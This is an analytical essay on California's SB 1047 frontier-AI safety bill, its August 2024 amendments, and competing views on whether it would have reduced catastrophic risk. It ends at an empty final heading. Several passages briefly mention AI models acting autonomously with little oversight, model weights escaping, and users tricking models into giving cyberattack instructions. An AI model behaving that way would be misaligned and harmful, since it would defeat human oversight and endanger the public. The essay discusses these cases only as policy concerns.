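# Would California's Amended SB 1047 Have Reduced Catastrophic AI Risk?

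## What the bill required and what the August 2024 amendments changed

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill covering the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required the companies that build them to plan for, test for and guard against a short list of disasters, including a biological attack carried out with an AI system's help and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature narrowed the bill in August and passed it at the end of the month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never became law, nobody can observe its effects directly. Any estimate of how far it would have lowered the risk of a catastrophe has to start with the text that reached the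 governor, which differs in several important ways from the version most debated that summer.

The bill had three sponsors, which in California are the outside groups that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May (Orrick, 2024). The Assembly amended it on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, and the technology industry strongly resisted the 3 July text (the July version). In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with further changes (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024), some of which came from Anthropic, itself an AI developer (Crouse, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments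 from Anthropic*, 2024). The drafts in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) are dated 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the resulting text (the amended bill) on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), an industry coalition still urged a no vote, arguing that no amount of adjustment could repair the bill.

### Which models and which harms

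The bill's definition of "covered model" determined who had duties, and its definition of "critical harm" determined what those duties aimed to prevent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, defined a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer had to estimate this cost reasonably, using average cloud prices. Fine-tuning (further training on additional data) of a covered model also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

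The bill covered a model only if it met both the operations test and the cost test. The main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, work out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a training run that just met the operations test would fail the cost test, so over time the cost test would have decided whether the bill applied in more and more cases. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, was to revise the operations thresholds by 2027 and every year afterwards. It could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation unless the legislature amended them.

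Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives": unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with fine-tuning below the threshold. The amended bill counted a copy in the last group as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a condition absent from the July version. Under a literal reading, a copy that somebody had retrained for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well have rejected the literal reading, since the bill called for its terms to be construed liberally. A harm could also still count if the original model had materially enabled it. But the gap mattered because cheap retraining is the obvious way to misuse a model that anyone can download.

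A critical harm was any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
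- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that, from a human being, would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", and it excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. The July version had excluded publicly accessible information without that qualification. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers that led to a bioweapon should count, even though every paper was public. The second was harm from a model combined with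 other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. The third, new in August, was harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Calvin's example was a malicious actor who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Because the list includes "storage", a developer could still be answerable, at least in principle, for what happens after someone steals a poorly guarded model.

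### A developer's duties in order

The first duties applied before a developer began training a covered model. It had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections, appropriate to the risk, against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The bill expressly included attacks by "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded intruders who stay in a network for a long time. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. This duty did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded, a point the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had stressed in June to reassure open-source programmers.

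The central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the risks of the model across its life. It had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care (the care that a reasonable person would take in that situation) to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to describe:

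- a testing procedure, including how it dealt with later modifications and with the chance that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one;
- the conditions under which it would shut the model down;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The bill made senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol as written. The developer then had to publish the protocol, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the state Attorney General the full text on request.

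The bill set no test score or capability limit and left each developer to write its own standard. As a check on that standard, it required developers to take reasonable care and to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Much of the bill's value therefore depended on how demanding the developers' protocols were and on who would notice if they were weak.

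The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the specific tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The bill prohibited releasing the model or using it beyond those three purposes if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

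Under the prohibition, no official had to approve a release, and the developer made the first judgement about what risk was unreasonable. The prohibition also covered use inside the company, so a developer that used a new model to work on its own software or research would have had to meet the same condition as one selling access to customers. The prohibition did not cover training or reasonable evaluation, but other duties did. The developer had to meet the cybersecurity, shutdown and protocol requirements, take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and report any safety incident affecting the model, even one during training or testing.

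Once a model was in use, the developer had to review its protocol and re-evaluate its safeguards every year. From 1 January 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor each year, who would have access to unredacted materials and would report on compliance, any breaches and the company's internal controls. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the report. Each year, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, also had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. In the statement, the company had to assess which critical harms the model might cause, explain how the signing officer had verified compliance, and assess the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough. This last requirement was unusual because it would have given the state a company's own account of how its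 safety plan might fail.

Developers also had to report any AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request; the theft, leak, escape or malicious use of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model); a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; or unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm. The amended bill did not provide for publishing these reports.

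The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to cut off the customer's computing resources. The requirements applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

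The bill's requirements would have applied in stages. The text gave no general starting date, so the core duties would have applied from 1 January 2025 under California's default rule for new statutes. The yearly audits and the civil penalties for harmful violations would have begun on 1 January 2026. Binding rules for auditors, the first state guidance on preventing critical harms and the revised compute thresholds were due by 1 January 2027. Auditors would therefore have worked through 2026 with only "best practices for auditors" to follow.

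### What changed between July and August

The table compares the July version of the bill (LegiScan's *Bill Text*, 2024) with the enrolled text. The last column shows whether each change weakened or strengthened the bill's constraints.

| Provision | July version | Amended bill | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties on developers | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for any violation from 2026 | Same maximums, but only for violations that cause death, injury, property harm or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety | Weaker |
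| Injunctions | Only for models that have caused harm or pose an imminent risk; shutdown and deletion named | No such condition in the bill; shutdown and deletion not named | Mostly stronger |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, with four factors for courts | Weaker, by a disputed amount |
| Frontier Model Division | New state office to review filings and advise the Attorney General | No such office; existing agency writes rules and guidance, subject to a board's approval | Weaker |
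| Perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement with no perjury clause | Weaker |
| Protocols | Full copy to the Frontier Model Division; no duty to publish | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General; full copy to the Attorney General on request | Stronger |
| Audits | Yearly from 2028; non-binding guidance | Yearly from 2026; binding rules due by January 2027; redacted reports public | Stronger |
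| Auditor penalties | None | Up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations | Stronger |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, plus a cost above $10 million | Weaker |
| Whistleblowers | Developers and contractors each run an anonymous channel; Attorney General or Labor Commissioner may sue | Contractors' staff may use the developer's channel; Attorney General alone may sue for the state | Slightly weaker |
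| Testing plans | Specific tests and sufficient results set before training | Testing procedure set before training; tests and results recorded before use or release | Weaker |
| Ban on unsafe use | Commercial and public use, if the model "can" cause critical harm | Also internal use beyond training and evaluation, if the model "will" cause it | Mixed |

The change to penalties weakened the bill most. Under the July version, the developer of a model that cost $100 million in computing could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation of any kind, including a missing or inadequate protocol. The amended bill allowed such a fine only once the violation had hurt someone, caused damage to or loss of property, or become an imminent threat. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Press and advocacy accounts often got the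 amendments wrong. Consumer Watchdog, for instance, wrote that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after an event, but the enrolled text contains no such limit. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported the bill's passage but still described the Frontier Model Division and the reasonable assurance standard, both of which had been removed.

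The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and, with it, several of the division's functions. Calvin wrote that its three most important responsibilities (updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) moved to the Government Operations Agency. The Board of Frontier Models remained to approve that work and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The functions that were dropped included reviewing developers' yearly certifications and publishing a summary of the findings, advising the Attorney General on possible violations, publishing anonymised incident reports, and charging fees to pay for this work. Under the amended bill, developers' filings would have gone to the Attorney General, with no specialist staff provided to read them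 and no fees to hire any. Incident reports are of limited use to a lawyer who cannot tell a serious control failure from a trivial one. A determined Attorney General could have hired specialists anyway, but the bill did not require it.

The amendments changed the legal standard less than the wording suggests, because the July text already specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The change in testing was probably the greater loss in practice. The July version required a developer to name, before training, the specific tests and the results that would be good enough, so the developer committed to them before it had a finished model and a launch date to protect. Calvin defended dropping this requirement on the grounds that testing is iterative and a developer may be unable to specify tests so early. He has a point, since a test devised for last year's model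 may be useless for the next one. But the amended bill let a developer decide what counted as a passing result after it had seen the model perform.

The amendments also strengthened the bill in some ways, which the official account undersold. Calvin described the new binding rules for auditors but did not mention that audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, a large difference in such a fast-moving field, or that the ban was extended to internal use. The definition of critical harm also expanded. In July the cyberattack clause covered a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack, and the final text added a model that conducts the attack itself. Publishing protocols and audit reports would let outside researchers, journalists and competitors examine them, but the state would no longer receive the full protocol automatically and would have to ask for it.

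The auditing provisions contain two drafting errors. The penalty clause cites the paragraph on publishing audit reports, but the context calls for the next paragraph, which covers auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations. The provision requiring compliance with the state's audit rules mistakenly cites the subdivision on compute thresholds. Neither error would have mattered much, because the penalty clause also covered any auditor who intentionally or recklessly violated the audit provisions.

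The remaining amendments changed less than the debate over them suggested. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs $30 million, so the new $10 million floor would have exempted nobody from a developer's duties until computing prices had fallen by two-thirds. Removing the perjury clause ended one source of criminal liability for executives, but according to Calvin, existing law on false documents still applied to the new statements. Calvin also listed the public release of whistleblower complaints as an addition, although the July version already allowed it. Both versions protected employees, including contractors and corporate officers, who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, even one outside the bill's thresholds and even if their employer had broken no law.

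### Lower risk compared with what

Whether the amended bill would have reduced risk depends on what it is compared with. Newsom chose between signing it and going without it, so the relevant quantity is the probability of at least one critical harm after the veto minus the probability had he signed. This differs from comparing the bill with a world that has no safety practices at all, where almost any of its duties looks valuable, or with the July version, against which it looks weaker on enforcement but stronger on disclosure.

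That baseline already included a good deal of safety work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill in June partly because its risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement", and the California Chamber of Commerce pointed to voluntary commitments that many of its members had made to the White House. If companies were doing these things anyway, the bill would have added only what legal force could secure, such as protocols that a company could not quietly abandon or tests that it would otherwise have skipped. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models after the veto, and SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The bill's effect should therefore be measured against voluntary practice for 2025 and, from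 2026 onward, against a weaker statute that might never have existed had SB 1047 passed.

The probabilities also need to be estimated separately for misuse, model theft and loss of control, because the bill did not address them equally. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to build a weapon or attack infrastructure. Assessment before release, safeguards and the ban on unsafe release all addressed it, but only for models above the thresholds. Theft leads to misuse by people the developer never chose to serve, and the bill addressed it mainly through the cybersecurity duty, which applied even before training began. Loss of control means that a model does serious damage while acting with little human oversight. The shutdown capability, the testing procedure and the limits on internal use addressed this risk, as did incident reporting, if a smaller failure came first and someone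 acted on the report. A single percentage for "AI risk" would hide the possibility that the bill helped with one of these risks and did almost nothing about another. It would also hide differences in scale, since a $500 million cyberattack and an engineered pandemic each count as one critical harm.

The bill's likely effect depends on the period considered. In 2025 it would have required protocols, tests and reports, but not audits, and the new civil penalties would not yet have applied. It would not have taken full effect until January 2027, so events up to the autumn of 2026 are evidence only about its early, incomplete form. Over a longer period, the audits and the state's rules would have time to work, but the legislature would also have more time to amend the statute, and Congress to displace it. By its own terms, the bill would not have applied where federal law pre-empted it.

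## Three views of what the amended bill would have done

Between the committee amendments of mid-August 2024 and the veto on 29 September, people who had followed the bill closely gave three estimates of its effect. Some thought the amendments had removed the parts most likely to prevent a disaster. Others thought the bill was somewhat weaker but would still make developers more careful. A third group expected little protection from either version because they thought the bill targeted the wrong thing. People's estimates did not always match their position on the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, urged Newsom to sign it while complaining that legislators had badly weakened it. Two members of Congress who asked the legislature to reject the bill praised its whistleblower protections.

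### Too weak to prevent a disaster

The technology ethicist Carissa Véliz listed four things the amendments had removed: the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, the new state agency, certification under penalty of perjury, and the reasonable assurance standard. Marcus quoted her list with approval in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. The first item is overstated, because the Attorney General could still seek injunctions, but the state had lost most of its power to fine a company before harm occurred.

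Marcus wrote that the state could use the new text "only after something really bad happens". He thought the reasonable care standard was somewhat weak, and he expected companies worth billions or trillions of dollars to overcome it in court. A case might also take many years. He thought a developer that foresaw this might gamble and leave its lawyers to deal with the consequences.

*California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) made a similar complaint. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that works on AI safeguards, had admired the February draft for its duty of care, its enforcement agency and its threat of lawsuits. They wrote that the technology lobby had since turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They compared the amended bill to holding an offshore oil driller accountable for negligence only after a spill, without regulating how it drills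 beforehand. Like Véliz, they overlooked injunctions. But their comparison also applies to financial incentives, because a driller that saves money on maintenance every year and pays only if the well blows out has a reason to keep saving.

Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill, but in *Guide to SB 1047* he set out a further objection to relying on lawsuits, on behalf of people who wanted the bill to do more. On this argument, penalties after a catastrophe are useless if everyone is dead or the developer cannot pay for the damage, and they cannot retrieve a model that is already on the internet.

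An invented example shows why the ability to pay matters. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $50 million, even if every victim wins in court. A $200 million precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saves. If the disaster would leave no courts, or nobody to bring a case, the expected payment falls to zero. The company's staff would have their own reasons to avoid such a disaster, but they would have those reasons without any law, so they do not count in the bill's favour.

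The civil penalties would have done little to close the gap. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation was $100 million, a fifth of the $500 million in damage at which the bill counted a cyberattack as a critical harm. The state could also have claimed damages, but the same limit on what a company can pay applies to those.

Mowshowitz also worried that if every leading company took the same reckless risk, each could cite the others' conduct as evidence that its own was reasonable. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same trade do, and the bill required them to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of its peers. He also noted that without the Frontier Model Division, perhaps nobody in state government would learn enough to notice a problem, and that cheaper computing or better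 algorithms might let someone train a dangerous model for less than $100 million, outside the bill's reach.

Many people who work on AI safety wanted a stronger law, as Calvin acknowledged on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 19 August. He mentioned proposals for licences, government testing, and strict liability, which makes a company answer for harm however careful it was. The bill had none of these. Before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Taken literally, that phrase meant that the amended bill, with narrower penalties and no dedicated office, fell below the minimum. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, did not draw that conclusion and continued to back the bill.

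The case for this view has five steps:

1. Some of the harms that the bill names cannot be reversed or paid for, and nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied or the public has downloaded.
2. A law that lowers the risk of such harms must therefore change what developers do beforehand.
3. Under the amended bill, a developer with a poor safety plan faces no large fine until harm has happened or is imminent, and no specialist office is looking for poor plans.
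4. A lawsuit afterwards comes too late and costs too little, compared with the harm, to make up for this.
5. A developer under commercial pressure to cut corners would therefore still cut them.

### Weaker but still useful

Defenders of the amended bill accepted most of the same facts about what it had lost. They put more weight on what a written plan does to a company that has to publish it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

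1. Developers understand their own models better than a state office could, and the field changes too quickly for fixed rules, so a useful law has to leave the choice of precautions largely to them.
2. Without a law, competition wears those precautions down, and nobody outside a company can check whether it still takes them.
3. The amended bill makes every developer of a covered model write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and hire an outsider to check it each year.
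4. Outsiders can criticise a weak plan before any harm, and a court can treat it as a sign of negligence afterwards.
5. A company that foresees both will take more care than it otherwise would, at a cost that is small beside a $100 million training run.

Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, described the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law. Leading companies had made such commitments to the White House and again at a summit in Seoul, on matters such as testing for serious risks and cybersecurity. He did not trust companies to keep them while racing to release products. He said that companies, left alone, choose money and speed over safety, and he called this a collective action problem because a company that slows down by itself loses ground to the rest.

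Calvin said that companies already had a duty to take reasonable care, but that many people in the industry believed software was somehow exempt. He thought a statute would draw their attention to the duty in a way that scattered court decisions had not. He also liked that a developer would owe no damages if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, objected that the bill would still impose financial and other burdens. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what training costs, and compared it to home insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down.

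Calvin conceded that the bill would miss some dangerous models. He argued that if somebody can build one for $10,000, it will spread regardless of California's liability law, so the law should apply at a level of spending where it can influence behaviour. He thought the bill was "remarkably modest" but still a significant step, roughly as important as the European Union's AI Act.

The most careful estimate on this side came from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits of the new text "likely outweigh its costs". In an earlier letter, Anthropic had declined to support the bill as it then stood and proposed extensive changes. It judged the amended version to be about halfway between the original and its proposal.

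Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make every developer adopt a safety and security protocol and be honest about it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar frameworks, but some companies had none and others had been vague, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic also expected the bill to deter carelessness by making clear that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, and by tying that responsibility to the quality of the developer's protocol. It hoped the bill would encourage research as well. Best practice in such a young field has to come from original scientific work, and a company has more reason to fund that work if a court may later ask which risks it should have foreseen.

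Anthropic was not certain of its verdict. Auditors, following state rules, would have had to check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's best reading was that this would not amount to needless enforcement before harm, but it found the wording ambiguous and worried that badly run audits would neglect the core safety questions. It also called the Attorney General's remaining power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach". Its other complaints concerned the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought were open to abuse.

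Anthropic saw reason to act soon because it expected that people might be able to misuse AI systems seriously within one to three years. But methods for reducing the risk were still changing quickly, so instead of detailed rules it favoured laws that require a safety process without dictating what the process contains. It did not think disclosure was enough, because companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability. Anthropic's view should be discounted somewhat because it had an interest in the bill, which would have made its competitors adopt a practice that it had already paid for.

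Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considered the amended bill essentially a transparency law. He expected developers to publish their plans, and outsiders to read them and object to poor ones. If a company ignored the objections, outsiders could increase the public pressure, and in a sufficiently dire case the Attorney General could go to court. If a disaster happened anyway, the plan and the audit reports would help victims' lawyers show whether the company had taken reasonable care. In his short summary, he also wrote that developers would publish their test results. But the enrolled text required them only to record the results, as he noted in his clause-by-clause reading, so outsiders would have had less to examine than the summary suggests.

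He found it "rather scary" that serious fines would mostly have to wait until after large harms, and would have liked a stronger bill. He still thought the amendments had improved the trade-off, because they cut the bill's costs by more than its benefits. Audits were the expense he took most seriously. A lightly traded prediction market gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, which is half a percent of the computing cost of the cheapest possible covered model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the host similarly judged that the new version was less ambitious and probably better, and that its primary effect would be to make frontier companies develop and publish safety plans.

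Marcus belongs in this group too, despite his complaints. He thought the bill would be worthwhile if fear of it made even one company think through its actions. He also wanted companies to know that the quality of their safety work would matter in court, and he cited Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's point that negligence law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. Bengio gave Marcus a different reason for passing the bill, writing in an email that it would "show that you can continue having innovation while forcing some safety precautions". The bill could have had this value as a precedent even if it prevented nothing itself.

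### Little effect in either form

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing.

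Mowshowitz had already answered part of this in August. He argued that cost and computing power only determine which developers have to look for danger. What they must do next depends on what their tests find, so a company whose expensive model proves harmless can carry on, although it would still have to complete the yearly audit and the paperwork. After the veto, he added in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards in question mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Neither answer deals with small models, which the bill did not cover. That omission limited what the bill could achieve, but it would have made matters worse only if legislators or the public became less vigilant because the bill existed. Newsom's warning about false security depends on that assumption.

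Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in Congress, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Requiring developers to test their models does little good if nobody knows which tests predict a disaster. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred rules aimed at harms that were already visible, such as scams and non-consensual pornography. Both had also signed an earlier letter to Newsom, in which eight members of the state's congressional delegation saw "very little public safety benefit" in the bill, as Pluribus News reported.

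Lofgren and Eshoo expected the bill to have a "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If California restricted the open release of a modified model, someone in another state could still release it and Californians could download it. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. Calvin pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, regardless of where it was headquartered. That covers the large developers, but not someone elsewhere who downloads a model and modifies it. Despite their doubts, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower provisions and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, which they thought would reveal more about the true risks of frontier systems.

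Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, had criticised the bill since its introduction. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he predicted that it "will probably make AI worse, even if it makes it, in some sense, safer", and he was not confident that it would make AI safer. He argued that the safety standards it demanded did not exist. Because users could already trick nearly any model into giving what a court might call precise instructions for a cyberattack, he feared that developers would in effect face strict liability, especially if they released their models openly. He also thought that the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because the Board of Frontier Models would handle most of its important functions and the board's guidance would become rules. Véliz, by contrast, had listed the loss of the division among the main damage done to the bill.

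Ball's opposition depended on the evidence available in 2024. He allowed that models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible, and that a rich company might ignore good practice and release one openly. If so, he wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to reduce foreseeable harm. But he did not think anyone had yet shown that this was the case, and he put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters.

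The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general objection in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the setting in which people will use it. They also criticised policymakers for seeking a computing threshold above which models become dangerous and for settling on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". The essay, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted in March 2024, five months before the amendments, does not discuss SB 1047, but the bill used the same number.

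One of their examples is phishing, in which an email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked web page, which the model isn't shown, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. They made the same argument about biological weapons. Information on how to create pathogens is readily available, they wrote, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

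If this is right, a developer could honestly complete every assessment the bill required and still not know whether its model would enable a critical harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers strike. They thought testing was most useful as an early warning of what attackers could now do, and that outsiders should lead it. A developer has little reason to look hard for a dangerous use it cannot prevent, because if it found one, it would have to admit to releasing the model despite knowing about it. The bill, however, left the pre-release assessment to the developer.

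*AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse. It says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents, and it does not dismiss testing models or training them to refuse requests as useless. The argument therefore has little bearing on the bill's provisions against theft and loss of control, such as the cybersecurity and shutdown duties. The bill's exclusion for readily available information also had an effect similar to the essay's proposal that assessors count only the risk a model adds to what is already possible. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

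Another, simpler reason to expect little from the bill is that it overlapped with what companies were already doing voluntarily. Rodriguez had the impression that nearly all the big AI companies had adopted some version of these policies. Calvin repeatedly used the companies' own claims to show that compliance was affordable, but the same overlap suggests the bill would have had less effect on risk.

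Calvin replied that competition makes voluntary practices easy to drop. Anthropic itself gave up its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate in February 2026. Marcus similarly complained that OpenAI had talked big about investing in safety research and then failed to deliver. Both replies concern whether companies keep their commitments, so a list of existing safety policies cannot settle the matter.

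None of these critics made the whole case alone, but their points combine into one argument:

1. The danger of a model depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which other tools, so its training cost is a poor guide.
2. Tests and standards that could separate a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one do not yet exist.
3. People who intend serious harm can use models that fall below the thresholds, or versions that somebody has released elsewhere.
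4. The developers above the thresholds already do most of what the bill requires.
5. The bill would therefore change little about the risk, in its July or its August form, and it might persuade the public that the state had the problem under control.

### Where the three views part

People on all three sides agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggested. Marcus, Calvin, Lofgren and Eshoo all wanted to protect whistleblowers. Calvin and Mowshowitz accepted that negligence law already applied to AI developers, and Anthropic shared the critics' view that methods for reducing catastrophic risk were immature. Five questions divided them:

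| Question | Too weak | Weaker but useful | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the state act before harm? | Hardly, with no early fines and no specialist office | Yes, by injunction in serious cases | Perhaps, but without sound standards to apply |
| What would liability add? | Little, if the harm is too large to pay for | A clearer duty and better evidence in court | Mostly uncertainty, above all for open models |
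| Would disclosure change conduct? | Not without penalties behind it | Yes, through criticism and fear of lawsuits | Little, if leading developers already have plans |
| Would audits and insiders find faults? | Perhaps, but the state might not act on them | Often enough to matter | Insiders might; audits lack agreed standards |
| How would the bill affect later law? | Legislators might think the job done | It would make further safety laws easier to pass | It would prepare heavier rules on a poor basis |

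Injunctions before harm remained legally possible, so the dispute is over whether the state could have obtained one in practice. An official without specialist staff would have had to learn of a dangerous practice in time and then persuade a judge that the developer had broken the law. Mowshowitz thought this was possible in a sufficiently dire case but called it "a high bar to clear".

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm is too large for a developer to pay for. The largest developers could pay $500 million in damages for a cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit might influence how they guard against one, but no developer could cover the damages from an engineered pandemic. Even for the cyberattack, the bill's contribution would have been only the deterrence it added to existing negligence law.

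Defenders of the bill based their case mainly on disclosure. For disclosure to reduce risk, companies must publish plans specific enough to criticise, outsiders must have the skill and time to read them, and managers must change course when criticised. Any of these conditions could fail. Companies might write plans too vague to violate, or decide that bad publicity would hurt them less than a delayed launch.

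Even supporters had doubts about the audits. Anthropic worried that they would stray from the core safety questions. Mowshowitz noted that an auditor who lied about a model that cost at least $100 million to train would face a first fine of only $50,000, and he wondered whether some would consider the fine worth paying. An insider may see a fault that an auditor misses, but reporting it helps only if somebody with the power to act believes the report.

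Supporters and critics made opposite predictions about how the bill would affect later legislation. Eleveld and Jaisimha feared that if it passed, legislators would consider AI dealt with. Marcus saw the same risk, but he was more afraid that a defeat would teach people that large technology companies always win. Ball thought the bill was clearly laying the groundwork for further regulation, and Calvin suspected that this prospect explained much of the opposition. Mowshowitz saw no plausible way that rejecting the bill would lead to a better one. Newsom promised to keep working on legislation, and a year later the legislature was considering SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "much narrower than its predecessor".

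## What the state could still do before a disaster

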